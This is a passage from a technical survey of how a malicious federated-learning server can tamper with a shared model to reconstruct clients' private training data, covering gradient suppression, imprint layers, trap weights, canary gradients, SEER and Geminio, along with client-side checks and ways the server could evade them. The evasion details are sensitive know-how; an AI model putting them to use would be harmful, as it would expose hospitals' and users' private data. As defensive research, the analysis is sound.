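Gradient suppression instead sends the abnormal model to the clients whose data the server does not want, and the victim may receive an untampered one. In that case, the victim can check every norm, sign and gradient in its copy and find nothing wrong. D-SNR does not help either, because the victim's ratio is normal and the silenced clients' ratio is zero divided by zero.

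The victim cannot easily ask other clients what they received because, as Kairouz and colleagues point out in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, clients have no clear way to set up secure channels that do not depend on the server. A survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), attributes the weakness partly to clients' failure to validate parameters, but a client working alone can validate only the parameters it received. Some protocols let clients compare what they received. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), for example, a client stops if the authentication codes for the model differ. In the standard protocol, the victim depends on other clients to act on what they see.

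### Withdrawing when the gradient is zero

Pasquini and colleagues suggest that any client computing a zero gradient should not take part in secure aggregation. If every silenced client follows this rule, the victim is protected even if it notices nothing. Only the victim is left, and a sound protocol never reveals a sum with only one contributor, so the server cannot remove the mask from the victim's update.

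The rule should rarely raise a false alarm in honest federations, because Pasquini and colleagues expect an entirely zero gradient to occur in honest training only through numerical errors or extreme overfitting. The biases of the last layer still receive a gradient under suppression, so a client that waits for every value to be zero will miss the attack. The client should also allow for the tiny non-zero values that a sigmoid network can produce, and it should examine the gradient rather than the change in the parameters, since weight decay changes the parameters even when the gradient is zero.

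A bigger problem is that the rule works only if enough clients follow it. Secure aggregation tolerates clients that drop out, and the server cannot tell whether a client withdrew deliberately or lost power. *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) states explicitly that the protocol stops only when too few clients remain. Bonawitz and colleagues set the threshold above half the clients. In a round of 100 clients with a threshold of 51, at least 50 must withdraw to stop the protocol. If only 40 run the test and withdraw, the other 60 complete the protocol, and the server gets the victim's update plus 59 zeros.

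*DIST-FL* (2026), which studies aggregation inside protected hardware, reports that thresholds vary between systems. It describes an attacker who reduces each round to the minimum number of clients. A server using gradient suppression would do better to invite as many clients as the threshold allows, because a single withdrawal would stop a round that had only the minimum.

The server can also use fake clients instead of silencing honest ones. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023), the server places the victim in a round with clients it controls, all of which return zeros. No honest client receives a suppressed model, so nobody withdraws. The paper notes that Google researchers once added 189 artificial devices to the real Gboard system for a study, which makes the idea plausible.

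Fake clients can also defeat the withdrawal rule even when honest clients follow it. In a round of 100 clients with a threshold of 51, the server can finish with 50 fake clients and the victim, even if the other 49 leave. Secure aggregation protocols assume that the server cannot control this many clients. The later version by Bonawitz and colleagues allows it to control fewer than a third, and relies on a trusted system of public keys to keep out fakes. With at most 33 fake clients, the server would have at most 34 participants after the other honest clients left, too few to finish the round.

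Finally, the server may make the other clients' gradients small instead of zero. Pasquini and colleagues suggest sending a well-trained model to most clients and a poorly trained one to the victim. The well-trained model produces small gradients because it makes few errors, so the victim's larger gradient should dominate the sum. Both models could come from honest training, which would leave no abnormal magnitudes or zero gradients to detect. The server would recover only a noisy version of the victim's update, and Pasquini and colleagues did not measure how noisy. They tested a variant that suppresses the gradient of only two parameters. The withdrawal rule fails against this variant because honest gradients also contain many zeros.

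## Weights of ordinary size in an abnormal arrangement

A server can separate the examples in a batch by arranging weights of ordinary size to control which neurons fire for which examples. It doesn't need to silence clients or use extreme parameters. The attacks in this section all target a fully connected layer, where dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives the input. Each row of the layer's weight matrix holds one neuron's weights, and a client has to look for unusual relationships within and between rows.

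### Identical rows with stepped biases

*Robbing the Fed* (2021) introduced the "imprint module", two fully connected layers that sort examples into bins. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights, v, so they all compute the same weighted sum v·x, such as the average brightness of an image. It gives each neuron a different bias, so each fires only if v·x exceeds its own threshold. The thresholds are the edges of the bins, and the server chooses them from similar data so that an example is equally likely to fall into any bin.

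Suppose four neurons all have weights (0.5, 0.3), with biases of −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. Of the two private inputs used earlier, (0.2, 0.8) gives a weighted sum of 0.34 and fires neurons 1 and 2, while (0.6, 0.4) gives 0.42 and fires neurons 1, 2 and 3. If the two examples send back errors of 0.5 and 0.3 as before, the client returns these averages:

| | Weight gradients | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
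| Neuron 2 | 0.14 and 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.09 and 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Difference | 0.05 and 0.20 | 0.25 |

Neuron 2 alone gives the useless mixture (0.35, 0.65). But only the first example fires neuron 2 and not neuron 3, so dividing the differences between the two neurons gives exactly (0.2, 0.8). Neuron 4 never fires, so neuron 3 gives (0.6, 0.4) directly.

The subtraction works only if an example's error reaches neighbouring neurons with equal strength, or in a ratio known to the server. The server therefore also sets the second layer's weights, usually all to the same value.

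Two examples that share a bin stay mixed. *Robbing the Fed* shows a batch of 64 small images reconstructed with 300 bins, where some images are grey because of such collisions. With 300 equally likely bins, about 52 of the 64 images should each have their own bin.

Wang and Li plotted the parameters of an imprint layer with 128 bins. Each of the 3,072 input values had the same weight in all 128 neurons, and the biases fell steadily from one neuron to the next, except for the first. The weights and biases need not be unusually large or small, because the server can multiply them all by the same number without changing which neurons fire. A size check would still catch a careless choice of v, the set of weights that the neurons share. If v measures average brightness, for example, every weight in the layer is equal, so the spread is zero. Drawing v at random avoids this.

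The original attack inserts the module near the front of the network, where it receives the raw image. Wang and Li point out that standard software such as PyTorch protects clients from this almost by accident, because it either reports an error or ignores the extra layer when a client loads the received parameters into its own copy of the agreed architecture. Scale-MIA, an attack that Shi and colleagues published in 2025, adds no layers. According to Carletti and colleagues, it puts the identical rows and stepped biases in the classifier's existing fully connected layers. The server recovers the network's intermediate summary of each image and turns it back into a picture with a decoder it trained on similar images.

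### Paired weights

Wang, Velipasalar and Gursoy (2024) use the mirrored pairs described earlier, in which at most one neuron can fire for a given example. In the following layers, the server arranges positive weights in blocks so that the error travels back along known paths. The attack separates examples by class, so, as *No More Guessing* notes, it needs a batch with only one example per class. If a class has several examples, the division gives their average.

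As with Scale-MIA, the division yields only an intermediate summary of the image, and a normal network discards much of the image before that point. The server therefore replaces the convolutional filters with pairs of filters, one with only positive weights and the other with only negative weights. Each pair gives an upper and a lower limit for each pixel, which the server averages.

The client can also check for these filters. If signs were random, all the weights in a 25-weight filter would share a sign about once in 17 million filters. Signs in trained filters are not random, and some filters in untampered models blur the image with all-positive weights, so one such filter is weak evidence of tampering. A whole layer of them, in matched pairs of opposite sign, would be hard to explain by ordinary training.

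### Trap weights

The "trap weights" of Boenisch and colleagues look far more like an ordinary random layer. For each neuron, the server picks half of the inputs at random and gives them negative weights drawn from a bell curve. It gives the other half positive weights of the same sizes, multiplied by a factor slightly below 1.

With a factor of 0.95, a neuron with four inputs might have weights of −0.4, −0.2, 0.38 and 0.19. These add up to −0.03, so an evenly grey image always gives a negative result and doesn't activate the neuron. The neuron activates only if the image is brighter where the weights are positive, as with (0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4), which gives 0.22. Few images in a batch will activate any one neuron, which is how the attack roughly doubled the share of ImageNet images that the server could recover perfectly.

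Boenisch and colleagues used scaling factors of 0.7, 0.95 and 0.99, and compared the results with a bell curve of standard deviation 0.5. The departure from that curve follows from the construction:

| Scaling factor | Mean absolute weight | Norm, relative to the ordinary layer | Signed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tampering) | 0.399 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.397 | 99.5% | −0.002 |
| 0.95 | 0.389 | 97.5% | −0.010 |
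| 0.7 | 0.339 | 86.3% | −0.060 |

At 0.99, no client could distinguish the sizes of these weights from those in an untampered model. A standard deviation of 0.5 is about 20 times what one common initialization rule gives for a layer with 3,072 inputs, but the server can shrink the whole layer without changing which neurons fire.

The row sums show the tampering much more clearly, and a client that computed them would see it at once. In an ordinary layer with 3,072 inputs and a weight standard deviation of 0.5, each neuron's weights add up to a random total, typically within about 28 of zero. With trap weights and a factor of 0.99, each positive weight almost cancels a negative one, so every neuron's total is close to −6.1, with a standard deviation of only about 0.12.

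The server could hide this by drawing the positive weights independently. But then more than a third of the neurons would have a positive total and would fire for many images instead of a few, which would make the attack much less useful.

If a network begins with a fully connected layer, the server can put trap weights in that layer and leave the rest unchanged. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, which the server has to turn into pass-through layers that copy the image forward. Garov and colleagues calculate that this changes about 98% of the weights in a ResNet18. Each altered filter has a single non-zero weight, a pattern they say never arises naturally. Adding noise to disguise the filters would make the reconstructions worse. Garov and colleagues also doubt that the method can work well in realistic networks, which discard detail between layers.

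For each filter in the first convolutional layer, Wang and Li suggest dividing the largest absolute weight by the sum of all the others. A random filter with 27 weights gives a ratio of about 0.1, and a pass-through filter gives infinity. Wang and Li also describe a similar attack on text models, in which the server sets the query weights in a transformer's attention layers to zero and parts of the key and value weights to identity matrices, which copy their input unchanged.

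### An attack that verifies its own results

The attacks so far don't show whether the server has recovered one example or a mixture. A person can check a recovered photograph by looking at it, but a mixture of two census records may look like a plausible record of a third person. *No More Guessing* solves this with VGIA (verifiable gradient inversion attack), which uses identical rows and stepped biases over several rounds.

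In each round, the server subtracts neighbouring neurons' gradients, as in the imprint attack, to get one vector for each bin. In the next round, it divides every occupied bin into smaller ones and changes the last layer's weights at random, which scales the error on each example by a different factor. The server can always rebuild the old vector by scaling and adding the new ones if each smaller bin holds at most one example, but it almost certainly cannot if two examples still share a bin.

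For instance, if both private inputs fall into one bin, the first round might give (0.14, 0.26). If the errors then change, the second round might give (0.14, 0.16). Neither pair is a multiple of the other, so the server can detect that the bin still holds a mixture.

In a test on 2,048 census records that a client processed as a single batch, the server recovered every record within 11 rounds and could certify them all by round 12. It needed only the limits of each input, not a sample of similar data. Under FedAvg, with 1,024 records and several local steps, it recovered about 260 to 860 records after 30 rounds. The victim, which is more likely to be a hospital than a phone, must take part in every round, so it has about a dozen chances to notice something.

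A client that looked would find the following:

- **First layer.** All 1,000 neurons have the same randomly drawn weights. Their biases rise in order, with even spacing in the first round and closer spacing around occupied bins later on.
- **Later layers.** Every weight and bias is positive. The values lie between 0.01 and 0.02 for the census and house-price data, and between 1 and 2 for the phone-sensor data and the images.
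- **Last layer of a classifier.** The weights for each class are a multiple of the same row, so the matrix has rank 1.

Size alone would expose the attack in some of these tests. PyTorch's default rule for a layer with 1,000 inputs draws weights between about −0.032 and 0.032, with a mean absolute value of 0.016. Weights between 1 and 2 are nearly a hundred times larger. Weights between 0.01 and 0.02 have almost the same mean absolute value as the default, but they are all positive. With 100,000 of them, the signed mean is about 260 standard deviations from what the default rule would produce.

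The first layer's biases may also be too large for its weights. If the server starts with the widest possible range for the small images, its largest bias must be about 1,200 times the typical weight, whereas the default rule gives weights and biases of similar size. Shrinking both would not help the server, because the ratio would stay the same.

*No More Guessing* points out that the server could use a more realistic-looking mix of positive and negative weights instead of only positive ones, with biases chosen to keep each later neuron permanently on or permanently off. All the settings the paper lists for VGIA use positive weights, though. In either case, the server needs a group of first-layer neurons that share one direction, because the attack consists of comparing them.

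### Four structure checks

Carletti and colleagues designed a test for these patterns. It needs no training data and no earlier model. For each fully connected layer with n neurons and d inputs, the client computes four scores:

- **Neuron diversity**, the average distance between two rows: D = (1 ÷ n(n − 1)) × Σ ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖, summed over all ordered pairs of different rows.
- **Rank ratio**, the rank of the matrix as a share of the highest possible: R = rank(W) ÷ min(n, d).
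- **Weight entropy**, which measures how varied the values are. The client sorts the weights into intervals and computes H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of weights in interval k.
- **Bias anomaly**, which adds one point if the biases rise from the first neuron to the last and one point if the gaps between them are equal, within a tolerance.

The client refuses to train if any score in any layer crosses its threshold. For the four-neuron layer above, with weights (0.5, 0.3) in every row, the standard thresholds give:

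| Score | Suspicious if | Result | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron diversity | below 0.001 | 0 | Yes |
| Rank ratio | below 0.8 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Weight entropy | below 3 bits | 1 bit | Yes |
| Rising biases | all rise | they fall | No |
| Evenly spaced biases | all gaps equal | every gap is −0.1 | Yes |

The entropy result is partly an effect of the tiny example, since even eight completely different weights would reach only 3 bits. In a layer of realistic size, entropy catches a v with few distinct values, such as average brightness, but would not catch a random v. If the intervals are 50 equal steps across eight standard deviations, weights that follow a bell curve have an entropy of about 4.7 bits, whether or not all the rows are copies.

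The bias test is also weaker than it looks. As written, it checks for rising biases, but the biases of an imprint layer fall. Their gaps are also usually unequal, because the server places the thresholds closer together where examples are common. VGIA's biases do rise, but the server could defeat both parts of the test by shuffling the neurons and reordering the next layer to match.

Diversity and rank do not depend on the order of the neurons, so they are the main checks for abnormal arrangements. For paired weights, only rank helps. The mirrored pair (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0.4) has a diversity of 1, far above the threshold, so diversity does not flag it. In a layer with 120 neurons and 400 inputs, pairing halves the rank from 120 to 60 and the ratio falls to 0.5, which the standard threshold catches. The "conservative" setting, which Carletti and colleagues offer to reduce false alarms,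 flags only ratios below 0.5, so it would pass this layer, and the client would have to detect the attack in the layers behind it.

None of the weight scores would reveal trap weights, because their rows are all different and random. The test also covers only fully connected layers, so it would miss pass-through filters. A client also needs to check the row sums and the filters.

The test is fast, taking 0.16 seconds for a ResNet18 and 2.1 seconds for a network with larger fully connected layers on a data-centre graphics card. As part of a combined detector, it helped catch every handcrafted attack in the experiments. But Carletti and colleagues ran each attack with its original code and settings, and a server operator who knew about the checks could adjust the attack.

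The server could adjust by using only some of the neurons. In a layer with 1,000 neurons and 561 inputs, the size that *No More Guessing* used for phone-sensor data, the highest possible rank is 561. If 440 neurons shared one row and the other 560 kept ordinary weights, the rank ratio could still be 1, and the average distance between rows would drop by only about a fifth. With fewer neurons to use, the server would need more rounds.

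Another option is to add a little noise. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs, identical rows and typical weights of 0.02. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 raises the diversity score to about 0.003, above the standard threshold, and gives the matrix full rank in exact arithmetic. The noise would matter only for examples very close to the edge of a bin, so most of the attack should still work.

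A client could respond by comparing the direction of every pair of rows. The cosine similarity of two rows is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and usually close to 0 for random rows with many inputs. Large groups of neurons with similarities near 1 would reveal rows that are identical except for the noise, and neighbouring neurons with similarities near −1 would reveal paired weights. This takes about as much computation as the diversity score. But trained networks can contain some near-duplicate neurons, so the client would still need a baseline for how many are normal.

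In the last step of Carletti and colleagues' procedure, a client that has refused to train notifies the server. This step is questionable because a malicious server learns from it which version of its attack failed.

### Why the gradient test misses an imprint layer

A client could examine its gradients instead of the parameters, using D-SNR, which detected gradient magnification by comparing the largest per-example gradient norm in each layer with the sum of the others. Wang and Li set the threshold at a ratio of 1, above which one example's norm exceeds the sum of all the others.

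In tests, gradient magnification raised D-SNR from 0.0271 to infinity. Inserting an imprint layer left D-SNR close to zero in every layer, even though anyone who plotted the weights would have seen the tampering.

D-SNR misses an imprint layer because the layer does not make one example dominate. Suppose four examples fall into four different bins and have gradient norms of 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 in that layer. The ratio of the largest norm to the sum of the others is 1.2 ÷ 2.8 = 0.43, which is unremarkable for a batch of four, since equal norms would give 0.33. Yet the server can recover all four examples. Under magnification the norms might be 1.2, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a ratio of infinity, and the server recovers only one example. D-SNR adds up each example's gradient over the whole layer, so it cannot detect that *different neurons* have separated the examples.

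Wang and Li also suggest a simpler explanation, that the calculation may have left out the inserted layer. Including it would probably not have helped, for the reason above. They report that D-SNR also misses trap weights. It misses SEER too, an attack in which the server trains the model to keep the ratio within the range found in honest models.

Calculating the ratio for each neuron would not fix this. If only one example activates a neuron, that neuron's ratio is infinite, but this happens in untampered networks too, as Boenisch and colleagues found with ordinary random weights. The client could count such neurons instead, but it would need to know what share is normal for its data and batch size.

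D-SNR is also uninformative for very small batches. With two examples, the larger norm divided by the smaller is always at least 1, so every model reaches the threshold.

### Honest models that would fail

Carletti and colleagues tested their checks on standard image classifiers with at least ten classes. They did not include pruned, quantised or low-rank models, and the formulas suggest that several of these would fail.

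Pruning sets unimportant weights to zero to make a model smaller. If it removes 30% of the neurons in a layer with 512 neurons and 512 inputs, the rank ratio falls to 0.7. If it removes individual weights, the entropy falls. With the intervals assumed above, a layer with 60% zeros has an entropy of about 2.9 bits, just below the threshold.

Quantisation restricts a model's weights to a few possible values. A layer that uses only three values cannot have an entropy above 1.6 bits per weight, so it always fails the entropy test.

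A 512 by 512 matrix of rank 64 has a ratio of rank to maximum rank of 0.125. If the model stores it as two thin matrices, each can have full rank for its shape and pass the check. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large language models, also trains pairs of thin matrices, but one matrix in each pair normally starts as all zeros. That matrix has zero diversity, rank and entropy, so a client that checked it in the first round would reject an honest model.

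**Freshly initialised models.** Random weights easily pass the diversity and rank tests. The biases are the problem, because many models start with all of them at zero, and the formula, taken literally, counts identical zeros as evenly spaced. A layer with two outputs, as in many yes-or-no classifiers, has only one gap between its biases, so it counts as evenly spaced in every round.

A client can avoid most of these false alarms if it knows how the federation builds and compresses its model. It can skip the bias test for very small layers and for biases that are all zero. It can also leave out rows of zeros when computing diversity and rank, because a neuron whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every example, so the server cannot use it to separate examples. The client still needs to count zeros to detect gradient suppression.

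## Tampering within the range of honest training

The checks so far detect parameters that honest training would not produce, such as a huge bias or a thousand identical rows. They fail when tampered parameters resemble honest ones. A server can do this by changing very few parameters, by sending genuinely trained models to the wrong clients, or by training the tampered parameters instead of setting them by hand.

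### A limit on every test

Honest models differ from one another because they start from different random weights and learn from different data. A test can therefore separate tampered models from honest ones only as far as the two groups differ in whatever the client measures. Suppose a client measures the norm of one layer, and the two groups spread out like this:

| Norm of the layer | Below 20 | 20 to 21 | Above 21 |
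|---|---|---|---|
| Honest models | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Tampered models | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The total variation distance between the groups is the most that their chances of falling in any one set of values can differ. Here the largest difference is 10 percentage points, for norms above 21, so the distance is 0.10.

Every test amounts to choosing which values to flag. Its true and false positive rates are the chances that a tampered model and an honest one have one of those values. It follows that

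true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

A client that flags every norm above 21 catches 30% of attacks and wrongly flags 20% of honest rounds. If it flags every norm of 20 or more, it catches 80% of attacks but wrongly flags 70% of honest rounds. The two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points under any rule.

A hospital that accepts false alarms in only 1% of honest rounds can therefore catch at most 11% of attacks. In this example it would catch at most 1.5%, because a norm above 21 is only 1.5 times as likely in a tampered model as in an honest one.

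The limit applies to one measurement. A client can avoid it by measuring something else, but not by processing the same measurement more elaborately. The distance between the mirrored and independent pairs of neurons described earlier is zero in every magnitude statistic and 1 in rank, so a test of rank separates them perfectly.

A server that attacks repeatedly also gives the client more evidence than one that needs only a single round. If the distance is 0.10 in each round and the rounds are independent, ten attacked rounds raise the limit to at most 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

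### Two parameters that reveal one photograph

Gradient suppression zeroes the gradients of whole models, which the affected clients can notice. Pasquini and colleagues also designed a version that is much harder to notice, the canary-gradient attack. It lets the server learn the answer to a yes-or-no question about one client, such as whether a particular photograph is in that client's training batch, but it does not reconstruct any data. It works under secure aggregation.

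The server picks one channel of a normalisation layer that feeds into a ReLU. The channel has two parameters, a scale and a shift. Suppose the scale is 1 and the shift is −3, and the server has trained the earlier layers so that the target photograph gives the channel a standardised input of 3.5, while other images give at most 2. The photograph produces 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, which passes through the ReLU. Every other image produces −1 or less, which the ReLU turns into zero. The scale and shift therefore receive a gradient only if the photograph is in the batch.

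The server sends this model to the target client. The other clients get a copy in which the scale and shift of that channel are both zero, so the channel is dead and contributes no gradient for either parameter. When the clients add up their updates, the two entries for this channel contain only the target's gradient. If both entries are zero, the photograph was absent. The rest of the sum mixes all clients' updates as usual.

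To train the canary, the server needs the target photograph and other images as negative examples. Pasquini and colleagues tested it on a ResNet20, a small image classifier, with three sets of photographs. They drew the negative examples from a different set than the client's data, which gave six combinations, and tried 50 target photographs in each. The canary always responded when the target photograph was present. Its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst setting.

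All the errors were false matches, usually caused by images that resembled the target. The test ran each batch once with the photograph and once without it, so an accuracy of 96% implies that about 8% of the batches without it set off the canary. A server that searched 100 clients for a photograph that only one of them held would flag the right client and about eight wrong ones. At 99% accuracy, it would flag about two wrong ones. The attack is therefore better for checking one suspected client than for searching many.

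#### What the clients can see

Two parameters are about 0.0007% of a ResNet20. If the network has 285,000 weights with a typical size of 0.05, its norm is about 26.7. Changing one scale parameter from 1 to 0 lowers the norm by about 0.07%. If the norms of honest models are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%, the total variation distance between the honest and tampered distributions is about 0.03, so a test of the overall norm is almost useless.

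A client that listed the scales of each normalisation layer could find the zero. But honest models can have zeros there too, and some standard recipes for residual networks start training with the scales in the last normalisation layer of each block at zero. Pasquini and colleagues put their canary in the last block. They also note that values other than zero would work. A scale of 0.1 and a shift of −0.4, both ordinary values, would silence the channel for any standardised input below 4.

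The gradient does not reveal tampering any better, because a channel's gradient is exactly zero whenever no image in the batch activates it, and this happens constantly in honest training. In a ResNet that Pasquini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the share of parameters with zero gradient grew as training went on. The last layers usually have the most zeros. The withdrawal rule fails against the canary because of these zeros.

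The model keeps almost all its accuracy for these clients too, because losing one channel has about as much effect as dropout, a common training technique that switches off channels at random.

The target's copy differs more from the honest model because the server has retrained the layers before the canary. The loss function in the paper trains only the canary, which could make the model worse at its real task. Pasquini and colleagues suggest training for the canary and the real task together to avoid this. The target could look for a channel that responds to only one of its images, but untampered networks contain such channels too.

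The server can adapt the canary to test for other things, for example by training it to respond to red cars. It can also test several clients in the same round by giving each its own channel.

### Honest models sent to the wrong clients

A server can avoid altering parameters by using the variant of gradient suppression in which the victim receives a poorly trained model and everyone else receives a well-trained one. The server only needs to save a copy of the model from an early round and wait until the shared model is well trained.

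Honest training produced every parameter in both models, so a client that tests whether its parameters could have come from honest training will always conclude that they could, however many statistics it computes. Only the timing is wrong, and a client taking part for the first time cannot check that.

The victim can see that the model performs badly on the victim's data, but this alone does not prove tampering, because every honest federation also starts with a bad model. If all clients refused to train on bad models, training could never begin. The other clients receive a model that performs well and have no reason to complain.

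Partial suppression leaves some noise from the other clients' gradients. Suppose the victim's gradient has a norm of 5 and those of 99 other clients each have a norm of 0.1. If the 99 gradients point in unrelated directions, their sum has a norm of about 1, and the victim's gradient stands out. If they all point in the same direction, their sum has a norm of 9.9 and hides the victim's gradient. With 999 other clients, the sum has a norm of about 3.2 in the first case and 100 in the second. Full suppression works equally well in a round of any size, but partial suppression gets harder as the round grows.

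### SEER: training the model and a secret decoder together

In the attacks on a fully connected layer, the server imposes a structure that makes division possible, and clients can look for that structure. Garov and colleagues designed SEER to avoid such a structure. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, using its own images to simulate a client. It then sends the model to a real client and applies the decoder to the gradient the client returns.

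The server first chooses a property that usually picks out one image, such as being the brightest in the batch. The decoder then has two jobs. A "disaggregator" removes the contributions of all the other images from the gradient, and a "reconstructor" turns what remains into a picture. Training minimises

reconstruction error + α × (what remains of the other images)

where α sets the balance between the two. The model's parameters change along with the decoder's, so the model learns to produce gradients that the decoder can separate.

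The disaggregator is linear, which means that applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. Suppose the gradient has only two entries, the disaggregator adds them together, and a batch contains three images:

| | Gradient | Norm | After the disaggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest image | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 3 |
| Second image | (2, −2) | 2.8 | 0 |
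| Third image | (−1, 1) | 1.4 | 0 |
| Sum | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 3 |

The server receives only the sum, (2, 1), but the disaggregator turns it into 3, which comes entirely from the brightest image. The client can compute all three gradients and will find nothing unusual, since the brightest image's gradient does not have the largest norm. It would have to know which combination of entries to examine, but only the server knows that, and a real model's gradient has millions of entries. This is why D-SNR, which checks for one dominant example, misses SEER.

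#### How well it works

Garov and colleagues tested SEER on a ResNet18. When the property was brightness or redness, SEER recovered a good copy of one image in a single round for 87% to 99% of batches of 64 to 512 small photographs. With larger ImageNet photographs in batches of 64, it succeeded for 82% of batches. When secure aggregation combined the updates of four or eight clients, SEER succeeded in 41% to 61% of cases.

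The server can use training data unlike the client's. A model and decoder trained on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, recovered images from 98% of batches of medical photographs of skin. The server needs to know the approximate batch size, however. A model trained for batches of 128 succeeded on 94% of batches of that size, but on only 42% of batches of 64 and 68% of batches of 256. Preparation takes up to seven days on one data-centre graphics card for small images and 14 for ImageNet.

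In a direct comparison on 100 batches of 128 images, SEER recovered 90 images, and neither D-SNR nor a check for pass-through filters flagged any of these attacks. Gradient magnification recovered 77 at its strongest setting, but only 4 of those escaped detection. At weaker settings, no more than 8 escaped detection.

A tampered model can pass two checks and still be distinguishable from an honest one. Garov and colleagues compared four SEER models with eight honest checkpoints, all from the same starting weights, and found similar values for both measures. This suggests that the total variation distance between tampered and honest models is small for those two measures, but it is weak evidence about the parameters as a whole. SEER's training objective has no term for classifying images correctly, so the tampered model may be bad at its official task. Unterthiner and colleagues could predict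 a small network's accuracy from simple statistics of its weights, so similar statistics might reveal a SEER model late in training, when honest models are accurate.

A defender could test this by training many SEER models and many honest ones, then fitting a classifier to tell them apart. The code is public, but each model takes several days to train, so a large collection would take a lot of compute time. The classifier might also fail if a server changed its training settings.

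### Geminio: asking for photographs in words

SEER lets the server choose images by simple properties such as colour. *Geminio* (Shan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lets it describe the images it wants in ordinary language, for example "any weapon?", even if the federation is training a model for an unrelated task.

Geminio works because an example with a large error usually produces a large gradient. The server starts with a randomly initialised model and a collection of unlabelled images. CLIP, a public model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, scores each image against the query. The server then trains its model to make small errors on images that do not match, while the errors on matching images stay large or grow. When a client trains this model, the matching photographs dominate the client's gradient, and the server reconstructs them with an existing search method.

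In one batch of 64 ImageNet photographs, three showed weapons, and the server recovered all three. In a larger test with batches of 256 small images, Geminio isolated 65% of the images that matched a query, and 66% of the images it isolated were matches. The server can prepare the attack with public images, as with SEER. Unlike SEER, Geminio needs the victim's individual update, so under secure aggregation the server would first have to isolate that update, for example by gradient suppression.

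Shan and colleagues argue that parameter inspection will not catch Geminio, and they compare the largest parameter in four models:

| Model | Largest parameter |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.35 |
| Geminio | 1.64 |
| GradFilt, an earlier attack on the output layer | 1,000 |
| Gradient magnification | 2,773 |

The maximum of 1.64 is nearly five times the clean value, so a client with a reliable baseline might well flag it. The paper describes it as close to the clean value, which is true relative to 1,000. The comparison includes only one clean model, so it does not show how often an honest model reaches 1.64. The server could also penalise large weights during training, which might lower the maximum without weakening the attack much.

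The gradients are a weaker point. If exactly one photograph in a batch matches the query, it should dominate the gradient and raise D-SNR. If several match, no single one has to outweigh the rest combined, and D-SNR may stay below its threshold. Carletti and colleagues found that SEER and Geminio both change a model's behaviour on the client's data enough to be exposed by a comparison with an earlier model.

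### Do batch normalisation and FedAvg limit these attacks?

Wang and Li accept that SEER is hard to detect by inspection. But they argue that it matters little in practice, because it depends on batch normalisation, which they consider outdated, and because FedAvg destroys whatever the server has built into the model.

#### The argument from batch normalisation

Suppose the server must fix a cut-off in advance, such as a certain brightness, and a batch contains B images. The best it can do is choose a cut-off that each image passes with probability 1/B. The chance that exactly one image passes is then

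B × (1/B) × (1 − 1/B)^(B−1) = (1 − 1/B)^(B−1)

The probability that exactly one image passes is 42% for a batch of 4 and 37.1% for a batch of 64, and it approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, for very large batches. Otherwise, either no image passes or several do.

Batch normalisation removes this limit because it rescales each value using the average and spread of the whole batch. For example, suppose one batch has brightnesses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and another has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A fixed cut-off of 0.6 isolates one image in the first batch and none in the second. After normalisation, the brightest image in each batch scores about 1.4 and the others score below zero, so a cut-off of 1 isolates one image in both. This lets SEER target the brightest image in any batch and succeed more than 90% of the time.

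Wang and Li point out that many newer networks use layer normalisation or group normalisation, which process each image separately. Federations also have reason to avoid batch normalisation, because the averages computed on different clients' data do not match and combining them can reduce accuracy. Wang and Li conclude that without batch normalisation, SEER falls back to 1/e and becomes ineffective.

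The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. An attack that recovers a private photograph from 37% of batches is serious. If a hospital trains on a fresh batch in each of five attacked rounds, the server has about a 90% chance of recovering at least one image. Wang and Li did not run SEER on a network without batch normalisation, so their paper does not show how often it would succeed there. Where the server chooses the architecture, it can choose one with batch normalisation, which is common enough in image classifiers that clients would not find it suspicious.

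#### The argument from FedAvg

Wang and Li argue that the many local steps in FedAvg pull the parameters towards the client's real task and away from the values that the decoder needs. They cite a test in which Garov and colleagues trained a SEER model honestly with eight clients for a few rounds, then attacked it with the original decoder:

| Rounds of honest training before the attack | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
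|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches with a good reconstruction | 94.2% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 89.2% | 25.8% | 6.1% |

The decoder still worked after three small steps but was nearly useless after five. That test used FedSGD and measured only the gradient at the end. A client that takes 240 steps would presumably ruin the decoder, but a FedAvg update adds up the gradients from every step, including the early ones, when the decoder still works. The result also depends on the learning rate, which is 0.0001 in the table and which the server usually sets.

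If the learning rate is low enough, the parameters hardly move during local training. Each step then produces nearly the same gradient as it would on the original model, and FedAvg behaves like FedSGD with one large batch. Shan and colleagues used this to run Geminio against a client with 256 photographs, which trained in batches of 8 for 32 steps before sending its update. With the query "storage for valuables", the server recovered a detailed picture of a safe. More local training weakened the attack, as Wang and Li would predict, but a learning rate of 0.000001 largely prevented this.

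SEER has another problem under FedAvg, because each local batch has its own brightest image and the update mixes them all. But when the model barely changes during local training, a sum over eight local batches closely resembles a sum over eight clients under secure aggregation. Garov and colleagues built a version of SEER for secure aggregation, and it succeeded 41% to 56% of the time. That version should therefore work against FedAvg with a few local batches and a very low learning rate, although this remains a prediction.

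#### Attacks that the two arguments leave out

Wang and Li extend their conclusion from SEER to all learned attacks. The evidence from other attacks does not support this:

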